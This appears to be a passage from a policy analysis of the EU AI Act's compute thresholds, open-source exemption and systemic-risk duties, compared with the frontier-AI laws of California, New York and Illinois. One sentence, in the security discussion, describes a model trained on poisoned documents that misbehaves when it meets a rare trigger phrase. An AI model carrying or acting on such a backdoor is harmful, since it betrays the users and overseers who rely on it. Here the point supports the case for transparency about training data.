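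Designation can cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose low training compute keeps it under the threshold however capable it is. For an open-weight model, the Commission could check many of the listed criteria itself, for example by counting the parameters and running its own benchmarks. It would have more trouble counting users, because people who download a model and run it on their own machines don't appear in the developer's records.

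If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider must meet the systemic-risk duties as soon as it is notified. The provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again.

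### The threshold and the list in October 2026

The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It doesn't appear to have done so yet. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's in-house research service has done some of the groundwork by publishing six reports by outside experts on how to categorise models, including one on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

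Under Article 52(6), the Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It has no deadline for doing so, and as of early October 2026 it doesn't appear to have published the list.

The missing list matters most for open-source models. A firm that wants to build on one is entitled to documentation from the developer if the model poses systemic risk, and otherwise usually isn't. Without a list, the firm has to estimate the compute itself or rely on the developer's statement. It can't learn of a designation or a successful rebuttal unless the developer or the Commission announces it.

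### When another firm modifies the model

Under the one-third rule, a firm that modifies DeepSeek-V3 becomes a provider once the modification uses about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of insurance documents uses about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute, so it takes on no duties as a model provider.

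Suppose a firm trains DeepSeek-V3 on another 10 trillion tokens. That takes 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to make the firm the provider of the modified model. Because it started from existing weights, the firm has to add the original model's compute to its own. The total, 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is still below the systemic-risk threshold. To cross it, the firm would need to train on about 30 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

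If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the much lower fallback threshold applies, which for DeepSeek-V3 is about 150 billion tokens. Developers of exempt models don't have to disclose their compute, so firms that modify those models are among the most likely to need the fallback, and to become providers after a modification that uses far less than a third of the original compute.

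A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a firm could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model and stay under the one-third threshold. Training a new model with the same amount would create a presumption of systemic risk. The one-third threshold is only indicative, however. The European Commission's criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that much training would very probably produce one.

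The Commission presumes that a modified systemic-risk model also has high-impact capabilities, so a firm that becomes its provider must notify the Commission and carry out all the Article 55 duties itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. For an open-weight model, that covers any change made by anyone who downloads it, if the change uses less than a third of the original model's training compute.

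### What changes for an open-source model

A developer whose open-source model is classed as posing systemic risk can still publish the weights under the same licence, but it loses the open-source exemption. It must then provide both sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative. It must also meet the Article 55 duties and, if the model crossed the threshold, notify the Commission.

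A developer whose licence caps the number of users never had the exemption, so classification adds only the notification and the Article 55 duties. If the Commission accepts a developer's arguments against the classification, the exemption should apply again, provided the licence and the published information still qualify.

A developer that plans an open release at 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows all this before training starts and can keep records as it goes. If the Commission designates a model after release, or later training pushes the total over the threshold, the developer has to document work for which it may have kept no records. The Commission makes allowance for information that a provider can no longer retrieve, but only for the training data of models that were on the market before August 2025.

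## The dispute over whether open release is itself transparency

The AI Act excuses open-source developers from documentation because lawmakers regarded an openly released model as already transparent. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* page, the Act's preamble states that general-purpose models under open licences "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. The recital also gives the economic reason that open software, data and models can help research, innovation and growth. Open-source developers add that compliance is hardest for those with the fewest staff.

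Critics mostly attack the claim that open release is itself transparency. If they are right, the exemption might still be worth keeping as a subsidy for small or generous developers, but lawmakers would have to defend it as one.

### The open-source developers' case

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act with extensive duties for developers of "foundation models", the forerunner of the Act's category of general-purpose models. It exempted open-source AI components in general, but not open-source foundation models. Six organisations responded in July with a joint position paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI is a research group that trains language models and publishes everything needed to repeat the training. The other signatories were Hugging Face and GitHub, which host models and code; LAION, which publishes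 training datasets; and Creative Commons and Open Future, which campaign for open knowledge. GitHub introduced the paper in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, warning that the Act "risks chilling open source AI development".

The six organisations' main argument is that people can check an open model for themselves. They say open models are "frequently more accessible to auditors than closed systems". Outsiders can rerun a performance test on an open model and disprove a company's false claim, without relying on what the developer chooses to write down. They may be unable to do this with a closed model.

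The paper has several examples of what outsiders did with open releases. They differ in what the outsiders needed:

| What outsiders did | What they needed |
|---|---|
| Adapted EleutherAI's models to Spanish and German | Weights |
| Found cheaper ways to fine-tune and run large models | Weights |
| Cleared up misunderstandings about reported benchmark results | Weights, plus the software for running and evaluating the model |
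| Traced an app's sexualised pictures of women to images in the training data | The training dataset and a tool for searching it |
| Studied when models repeat their training text | The training dataset, the order in which the model saw it, and copies of the weights saved during training |

The Lensa app turned people's photos into flattering illustrations using Stable Diffusion, an open image model trained on the public dataset LAION-5B. A reporter searched the dataset and found specific images that encouraged the model's bias. With only the weights, the reporter could have shown that the model was biased but would have struggled to show why. This is the paper's best example of public scrutiny, and it depended on access to the training dataset, which the Act does not require open-source developers to publish.

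The argument about scrutiny needs only a few skilled people to examine the weights and publish what they find. That probably works for famous models but less well for the thousands that nobody studies. Hardware can also be a barrier. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes, more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. A university lab can rent enough chips, but a reporter or a small charity usually can't.

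### Who bears the cost of documentation

The six organisations objected to several burdens in Parliament's 2023 text. The heaviest was a duty to set up a quality management system, which needs staff with both legal and technical knowledge, whom a volunteer project doesn't have. A duty to involve independent experts could have meant paying auditors. Open projects often borrow computing clusters, and only a cluster's owner can measure energy use accurately. Developers would have had to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years, with no legal entity to take this on.

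Most of these complaints no longer apply to any developer below the systemic-risk threshold, open or closed. The final Act doesn't require these developers to have a quality management system or an independent audit, and it lets them estimate energy use from compute. The open-source exemption therefore exempts open developers only from the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing an EU representative.

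It is hard to say how much that saves. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. But these estimates cover the Act's requirements generally, and the documentation in Annexes XI and XII should cost much less.

The smallest projects also tend to fall outside the rules. At the chip speed and utilisation in the Commission's example, 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 hours on an H100, or roughly $110,000 of computing at an assumed $2 an hour. A developer that owes any duties has usually used computing worth about that much or more, but it may not have had the money to buy it, or a lawyer. EleutherAI trained its models on donated computing, and BigScience, a project of more than 1,200 researchers that built the multilingual model BLOOM, used a French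 public supercomputer.

Some developers may have no duties under the Act, even for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, points to EU guidance on product rules under which occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are, in principle, not commercial. According to the guide, regulators will probably decide case by case. If hobbyists are outside the Act, the open-source exemption mainly helps companies and funded institutes, which can better afford to write documentation.

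The open-source organisations say documentation is normal practice. In their 2023 paper, they wrote that "Detailed documentation is in fact necessary for any successful open source project". Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* describes many of the practices the Act requires as "already common in the open source landscape". If so, the exemption saves less work for developers who already document carefully than for those who don't.

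The six organisations asked lawmakers to set baseline requirements for all foundation models on the market, covering transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. They wanted the more burdensome duties limited to models that are commercially deployed or exceed some threshold. The final Act excuses open-source developers from the technical documentation that these organisations were willing to accept. According to inno3, lawmakers designed this exemption hastily during the final negotiations in late 2023 and borrowed their idea of openness from software licences.

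The guide on Hugging Face justifies waiving the duties on the ground that they would be "redundant or impractical" for open models. A separate description of the architecture is redundant when the architecture is public, but a record of evaluation results, bias checks and training compute still adds information. Keeping that record should also be practical, since the developer has had to plan its training run and will normally have tested the model.

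The economic argument for the exemption is more robust because it doesn't depend on transparency. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) cites a Commission study that put open source's contribution to the European economy at €65 billion to €95 billion in 2018. That figure predates today's language models and comes from open-source software, which programmers can understand and rebuild from its source code. Developers can't rebuild a model from its weights, but they can build on it at a small fraction of the cost of training their own, whether or not the model is transparent.

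### What the weights leave out

The strongest statement of the opposing view is in the open-source organisations' own paper. They write that source code is usually enough to explain and reproduce what ordinary software does. It isn't enough for an AI model, because the training data, the training algorithm and code, and the evaluation datasets all affect the model's behaviour and are "not immediately apparent from inspecting the final AI system".

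Nobody can tell from the weights who labelled the data or scored the model's answers, under what instructions, or for what pay. An outsider may be able to infer some of what the developer filtered out from gaps in what the model knows, but can't recover the filtering rules or the reasons for them.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes open models, whose weights are publicly available, from transparent companies, which disclose significant information about their practices to the public. The researchers, who score AI companies on their disclosures, find that open developers tend to disclose more than closed ones but warn against assuming that any particular open developer does.

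A lack of information about training data also matters for security. Kazeeva cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which holds that models with published training data are safer to adopt than those with only published weights and code, because users have limited means to understand or fix vulnerabilities without the data. For example, a model could have learned from poisoned documents to behave badly in response to a rare phrase. Testers are unlikely to try that phrase by chance, but someone who could search the data might find the documents.

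If lawmakers abolished the exemption, the public would learn nothing new about any model's training data, because the documentation would go only to the AI Office and downstream firms. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards for open source* (2024) notes that the Act doesn't make clear whether the Office could publish what it receives. Giving journalists and researchers more information would require a duty to disclose it publicly, and there is no obvious reason to impose that duty only on open developers.

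Information about how a model is used is harder to provide, because the developer of an open-weight model usually knows little more than the number of downloads, so it could report little else under a documentation duty.

### Grades of openness

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let people use, study, modify and share the AI system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information must explain where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and say where others can get any datasets that are public or for sale. The developer doesn't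 have to release the data itself, which may include medical records or copyrighted text that it can't lawfully share.

An AI system either meets this definition or doesn't, whereas the Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three cumulative classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the weights, the architecture, a technical report, evaluation results, and a model card and data card, which are short structured descriptions of the model and its training data. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Class I adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and copies of the weights saved during training.

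| | AI Act's open-source exemption | Framework Class III | Framework Class II | Open Source AI Definition | Framework Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation results | No | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Description of training data | No, but a separate duty requires a public summary | Data card | Data card | Enough to build a substantially equivalent system | Data card |
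| Training code | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data itself | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A developer can qualify for the AI Act's exemption without publishing its evaluation results, which even the framework's lowest grade requires.

The AI Act and the Open Source AI Definition can also rank two models in opposite order. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, has a permissive licence, which is the main condition for the Act's exemption from documentation duties. But it failed when the Open Source Initiative tested its definition on existing models. The Initiative thought BLOOM would probably pass if its licence changed. BigScience released BLOOM with a search engine for its training data, but the licence forbids certain uses, which could disqualify it from the exemption. If both models were released today, BigScience might be the one that owed the documentation, even though it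 disclosed more about its training data than Mistral did.

Licences have the advantage of being easy to check. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, a critic in the thread *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?* argues that the new definition is unenforceable because its test is "subjective rather than objective". For software, the critic writes, people only have to check whether the licence is on an approved list and whether the source code produces the program. The critic suggests that a specification like the framework's Class I may be what is missing. The criticism of subjectivity is fair for the data requirement, since two experts could easily disagree about whether a description is good enough to build an equivalent system. It is much easier to check whether a dataset is available for download, but very few commercial developers would pass that test.

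### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming that a model is open while withholding most of what people would need to study or reproduce it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, rated more than 45 text and image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 dimensions, including training data, weights, code, scientific papers, licence and means of access. Many systems that their makers called open source were at best open-weight, and many providers withheld information about their training and fine-tuning data.

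Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that openness has many components and comes in degrees, so judging it by a single feature such as the licence is risky. They are right, but counting the components doesn't show which ones matter to different people. A startup may care only about the weights and the licence, and a novelist only about the training data.

Developers had commercial reasons to call their models open source before the AI Act. The label brings goodwill and recruits, and outside programmers may improve the model for free. The Act's open-source exemption adds a legal benefit, which developers can claim without prior approval.

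Yew and colleagues count this as a form of "avoision", meaning conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They treat the exemption as an implicit bargain in which a developer gets relief in return for providing something valuable to others. A developer can break the bargain by withholding parts of the technology or its documentation, or by putting the download behind a sign-up form or a restrictive licence. Yew and colleagues also suggest that a developer could break it more subtly, by publishing a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run, or by leaving out the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) that firms would need before using it in the EU.

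Yew and colleagues wrote before the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ruled out restrictive licences. The remaining tactic is to do only what the Act requires, by releasing the weights under a permissive licence with a description of the architecture and some usage notes. Calling this open-washing is a little unfair, since the developer has complied with the law. If the result is opaque, the fault lies with the Act's conditions.

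Kazeeva has a related complaint about Article 2(12), which exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. Lawmakers didn't define such systems, and Kazeeva argues that this encourages "openish" ones. But the incentive is probably weak because, as inno3 points out, the systems that remain after those exceptions had no obligations under the Act to begin with, so a developer gains almost nothing by presenting one as open source. The incentive to open-wash comes mainly from Article 53(2), which covers models and removes real duties.

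There is little evidence so far that any developer has changed its behaviour because of the exemption. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies they describe are hypotheses, supported largely by examples from other fields of law. The open-washing that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found happened before the duties took effect, though some providers may have been anticipating them.

### Relief in return for data information

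An intermediate position would limit the exemption to developers that also publish information about their training data. Open Future comes close to this position. It objects that the Act's definition of an open model omits training data, so the Act gives developers "no regulatory incentive to make training datasets available". Lawmakers seem to have expected open developers to publish this information out of habit, but Open Future argues that the releases of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral's models show there was no such habit. Yew and colleagues recommend that technical standards specify what developers must open to earn the exemption. Neither proposes wording for a data condition.

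Defenders of the Act can reply that lawmakers have already done something like this by keeping the public training-content summary compulsory for open-source developers. According to inno3, the template covers the types of content, the sources, the collection methods and, for scraped data, the crawler and the main domains. But the summary is a separate duty, not a condition of the exemption, so a developer that publishes a poor one may be fined but still doesn't have to write the other documentation.

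A data condition would therefore have to require more than the summary. The data section of Annex XI is the obvious candidate, since it also covers the number of data points, the cleaning and filtering, and the bias checks. A developer could then either give this information to the AI Office in confidence, along with the rest of the documentation, or publish it and be exempt from the rest. Developers that refused to publish could still release their weights under any licence.

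The condition would be a lighter burden than it might appear for the groups the exemption is supposed to help. EleutherAI and LAION already publish their datasets, and the six organisations wrote in 2023 that meaningful transparency about data should include its provenance, composition and processing steps. The condition would mostly affect companies that publish weights but not information about their data, often because disclosure could help rights holders sue them. Some of those companies might keep their models closed if they had to write the documentation anyway. The requirement seems unlikely to decide the matter, though, since documentation is a small burden compared with the commercial reasons for releasing or withholding weights.

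A more serious objection is that a description might not be enough for the people it is meant for. The reporter who investigated Lensa needed to search the actual images, which a paragraph about filtering methods would not have made possible. A novelist wants to know whether a particular book is in the data. Descriptions are more useful to specialists, such as researchers who study bias or engineers choosing a model for a hospital. To inform individual authors and journalists, the condition would have to require a searchable dataset, and the few developers willing to provide one hardly need the incentive.

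Requiring training data to be public would also probably take an amendment, because Article 53(2) lists what must be public and doesn't include it. The Commission can explain in guidelines what "information on the model usage" means, and a technical standard might add detail, but neither could easily add to the list.

The European Parliament has since recommended another way to reward disclosure about data. According to inno3, its March 2026 report called for a rebuttable presumption in copyright disputes, under which the law would presume that an AI provider had used any relevant protected work unless the provider could show full transparency about its training data. The French Senate passed a bill with a similar mechanism at first reading in April 2026. Such a presumption would apply to open and closed developers alike, and avoiding it could benefit a developer far more than being excused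 from documentation.

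## The dispute over reserving the heaviest duties for the largest models

In 2023 the six open-source organisations asked EU lawmakers for basic duties on every foundation model and heavier ones only for models that were commercially deployed or exceeded some threshold. The final Act also has two tiers, separated mainly by training compute. Many people who accept that some models need heavier duties would rather choose those models by how many people use them, what they can do in tests, or how big the company behind them is.

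### The case for a compute threshold

The Article 55 duties address dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Weak models can't give much help, so adversarial testing of every small model would mostly waste the testers' time. How well compute identifies the strong models is an empirical question, but supporters only need it to be a rough guide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of agreements and proposals, describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that need regulation. The Act follows this approach, since a provider whose model is over the threshold can argue that it should be exempt from the heavier duties, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

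Compute is also a rough guide to what a developer can afford. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million before salaries and failed experiments. A developer that can raise that much can usually pay a few specialists to test the model, though one that relied on donated computing may not be able to.

Timing is probably the best argument for a compute threshold. A developer has to plan its compute before training, so both it and the regulator can find out early whether the heavier duties will apply. California's 2025 law on frontier models, reproduced in an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires officials who recommend changes to its definitions to consider how early a developer can tell that a new threshold covers it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first criterion and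 fairly well on the second, since the arithmetic is easy even if the rules on what to count are not. It does badly on the third because outsiders rarely know how many tokens a developer used.

A compute threshold is also easier for small developers to check. A team that used 10^24 FLOP can establish in an afternoon that it is under the threshold, whereas a threshold based on dangerous capabilities would require the team to test for them first.

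Finally, open and closed models above the threshold face the same duties. If an open licence excused developers above the threshold too, a company could escape safety testing by publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, stresses that such a release can't be undone. But heavier duties for open developers would discourage releases that let outsiders check a model. Identical duties are a defensible compromise, although open developers may find some of them harder to meet.

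The drawback is that duties increase abruptly at the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, and concludes that a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure. In the EU, the increase is largest for open-source developers. One based outside the EU goes from two duties to ten when its model crosses the threshold, while a closed developer goes from five to ten. A developer planning an open-source release at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a reason to stop training at 9 × 10^24.

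### What the threshold does for open-source policy

An open-source exemption with no upper limit would cover even the most capable model in the world if its developer chose the MIT licence. Few lawmakers would accept that, and in 2023 the European Parliament took the opposite position, giving open-source foundation models no exemption. The systemic-risk threshold made a compromise possible, because lawmakers could ease the duties on open developers below it without settling whether openness makes powerful models safer or more dangerous. Models powerful enough to make that question pressing don't get the exemption.

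The compromise, though, uses one compute threshold to decide both which models fall under the safety duties in Article 55 and which open-source models lose their exemption from documentation. The Commission must update the threshold as the technology advances. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would free many developers from Article 55 and extend the open-source exemption to every qualifying model between the old and new thresholds. A developer that publishes a model under the MIT licence with the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, must now meet the safety duties and provide both sets of documentation. After the change, it would need only a copyright policy and a training-content summary, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

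There might be good reasons to stop requiring adversarial testing of a model that size, but they wouldn't justify letting its developer stop recording how much compute it took or what tests found. The Commission couldn't relax the testing requirement without also relaxing the recording requirement, because it can amend the threshold but not the exemption.

### Other places to draw the line

Each alternative would have a regulator measure something different at a different time, and each would leave developers a different way to stay below the threshold.

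| Line based on | What the regulator must measure | When it can know | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip-hours or tokens, from the developer's records | Before training | Stop just short, or distil a small model from a large one |
| Wide use, for basic documentation | Downloads and customers | After release | Release variants under several names |
| Tested capability | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | After training | Test half-heartedly |
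| Reach, for the heaviest duties | How many people and firms depend on the model | After the model has spread | Supply it through other firms' products |
| The company | Revenue, research spending or total compute | Every year, before any particular model | Do the work in a separate firm, or one with no sales yet |

The argument for requiring basic documentation for every widely used model is that people's need for information doesn't depend on training compute. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes needs to know where it fails, whether it took 10^24 FLOP to train or 10^26. Developers don't seem to provide more of this information for more popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted safety-related keywords in the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on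 Hugging Face. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, and the identity of the developer was a much better predictor. The paper calls for baseline disclosure requirements regardless of a model's popularity.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Long model cards score higher on keyword counts. All 500 models are popular, so the study can't show whether popular models are better documented than obscure ones. A rule with no test of size or use would also be very broad. Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. Many are presumably small variations on someone else's work.

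The EU already has a floor of 10^23 FLOP that would exclude most of these, and the one-third rule excludes minor modifications. With that floor, a regulator wouldn't need to count downloads. In the EU, then, this alternative would mostly mean repealing the open-source exemption and making some of the documentation public.

Tiers based on capability tests would follow the danger most closely. They would put a model that was cheap to train but could write working malware in the upper tier, and leave out a huge old model that couldn't. Özcan and colleagues would go further and let test results decide whether a developer should publish the weights at all. They want open release only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. The Act leaves room for a version of test-based tiers, because it defines systemic risk by capabilities and lets the Commission specify benchmarks.

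Getting test results that a regulator can trust is hard. Testers find out what a model can do by trying hard to draw out its abilities, and a developer that would rather not know can try less hard. For an open-weight model, testers also need to know what it can do after someone has trained it not to refuse requests. There is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish, so one company can release, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

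Testing also comes too late to tell a developer what precautions to take during training, and a developer would have to run the tests to learn whether they were required. Capability therefore works better as a second step. Compute could be used to pick out the models worth testing, and the test results could then determine which duties apply.

Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Hacker and colleagues draw on finance, where researchers use "systemic risk" for failures that spread between connected institutions, not for a property of one bank. If employers and lenders all rely on the same mediocre model and it is biased, the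 same error turns up in hiring and lending across the economy, and the model's training compute has little to do with it. A compute threshold can also catch an expensive model that hardly anyone uses.

That argument is strong for harms that grow with the number of users, but it doesn't work for a harm that one user can cause. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs a capable model, and one with 200 users could be enough.

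A reach test is also hard to apply to open-weight models, since nobody counts the people who run a downloaded model. Even if someone did, a developer might not learn that its model had 45 million users until a year after publishing weights it can't recall. A reach test would also miss some of the systemic failures that Hacker and colleagues describe. Ten banks could use ten different models, each with a modest number of users, and all make the same mistake because the models learned from similar data.

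*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models. Its main example is reasoning models, which developers make by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to an existing language model. Thresholds designed before this technique would not have covered these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. In future, developers may adjust a model's weights continuously, leaving no finished model to classify. A company is easier to identify, and its security practices and incident procedures cover everything it builds, including models it only uses internally.

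The point about reasoning models is weaker against current thresholds than against older ones, because the EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data towards the total, and the three US state laws below explicitly count reinforcement learning. The point about continuous training is harder to answer.

A company test would miss a small firm with one very dangerous model, and it fits open collaborations poorly. BigScience, which built BLOOM, had no company behind it whose revenue a regulator could have measured.

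### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on the largest models, all using the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

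All three laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than that. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The table compares the EU AI Act with the statutes as they appear in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

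| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Public documents from every developer over the compute line | Training-content summary (also owed below the line) | Short transparency report | Short transparency report | Short transparency report |
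| Further public documents from large developers | None | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries; yearly independent audit report |
| Reports of serious incidents to the authorities | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Open weights | Exemption for qualifying open-source models below the line, none above | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |

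The short transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The developer can put this in a model card. None of the three laws requires the developer to disclose the model's training data, compute or energy use.

In its safety framework, a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages models that it only uses internally. The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving, for example, a weapon or a cyberattack. The developer must comply with its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must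 explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The states have no open-source exemption because they give relief to smaller developers in a different way, by reducing duties for those with less money. Under all three laws, "deploy" covers making a model available for copying and modification, so publishing the weights counts as deployment and an open developer owes the same report as a closed one.

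Two hypothetical cases show how far this departs from the EU's approach. A charity with $50 million in revenue publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP under the MIT licence. In the EU, it must meet every upper-tier duty. In California, it must provide the short report, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $2 billion in revenue publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the same licence. It has the same duties as the charity in the EU, but the three states require nothing from it.

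New York's law doesn't apply to the state's accredited colleges and universities when they are doing academic research on AI models. Illinois has no such exception, but its law doesn't count making a model available as deployment if the main purpose is to research the model. A developer could therefore argue that a research-only release of weights requires no transparency report in Illinois. In the EU, by contrast, a model released under a research-only licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption.

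Firms that build on open weights face lighter duties. Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The definitions in California and New York depend on how much computing power the developer itself has used, so a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model does not seem to count either, unless its own training used an enormous amount.

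The revenue test misses a start-up that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sold almost nothing. However advanced its models are, it isn't a large frontier developer, so it must produce the short report but not a safety framework. New York's civil penalties for missing documents apply only to large developers. An established company couldn't avoid the heavier duties by moving the work into a subsidiary, because the test counts the revenue of affiliates under common control.

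More models will also cross the compute threshold every year. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number at a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If 200 models cross the threshold, many won't be near the frontier.

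From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions to the legislature every year, but the legislature would have to change the law to adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold itself. California's legislature also stated that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

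Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must each year hire an auditor with no financial interest in them and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but doesn't have to judge the quality of its safety framework.

### Who should publish and who should manage risk

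Documenting a model is a different job from making it safe, but the same thresholds often decide who has to do both. The Act requires providers in its upper tier to evaluate and mitigate risks and to report to the AI Office. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that signatories to the Code of Practice must give the Office unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and must not market a model whose risks they find unacceptable. California's law is mainly about publishing information, whereas the EU's rules are mainly about managing risk. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but lets them choose their own limits on risk, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less.

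A threshold suits risk management better. Adversarial testing and strong security are expensive, few people can do them well, and most of the benefit comes from applying them to a few models. Someone has to choose those models, preferably before training starts. A compute threshold makes that possible, and capability tests can correct its mistakes later.

A high threshold is harder to justify for basic information. Writing down what a developer already knows about its model takes little work, whatever the model's size. The benefit depends on who relies on the model and whose work was used to train it. The Act partly reflects this, because providers must publish the training-content summary whether or not their model is in the systemic-risk tier. But open-source developers must document their compute and test results only if their model is in that tier, and the three states require nothing,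 not even a release date, from developers under 10^26.

California's recent history seems to support the opposite view. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of very large models. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds*, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold but mostly requires disclosure. One could conclude that a crude threshold is acceptable for disclosure, where a mistake does little harm, but not for safety measures, where overlooking a dangerous model could be disastrous.

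Mistakes about which models to cover probably do more harm in risk management than in disclosure. But nobody can test every model thoroughly, so that is a reason to draw the line more accurately, for example by adding capability tests, rather than remove it. There is reason to apply disclosure duties to more models, because little harm is done if the developer of a harmless model has to publish two unnecessary pages.

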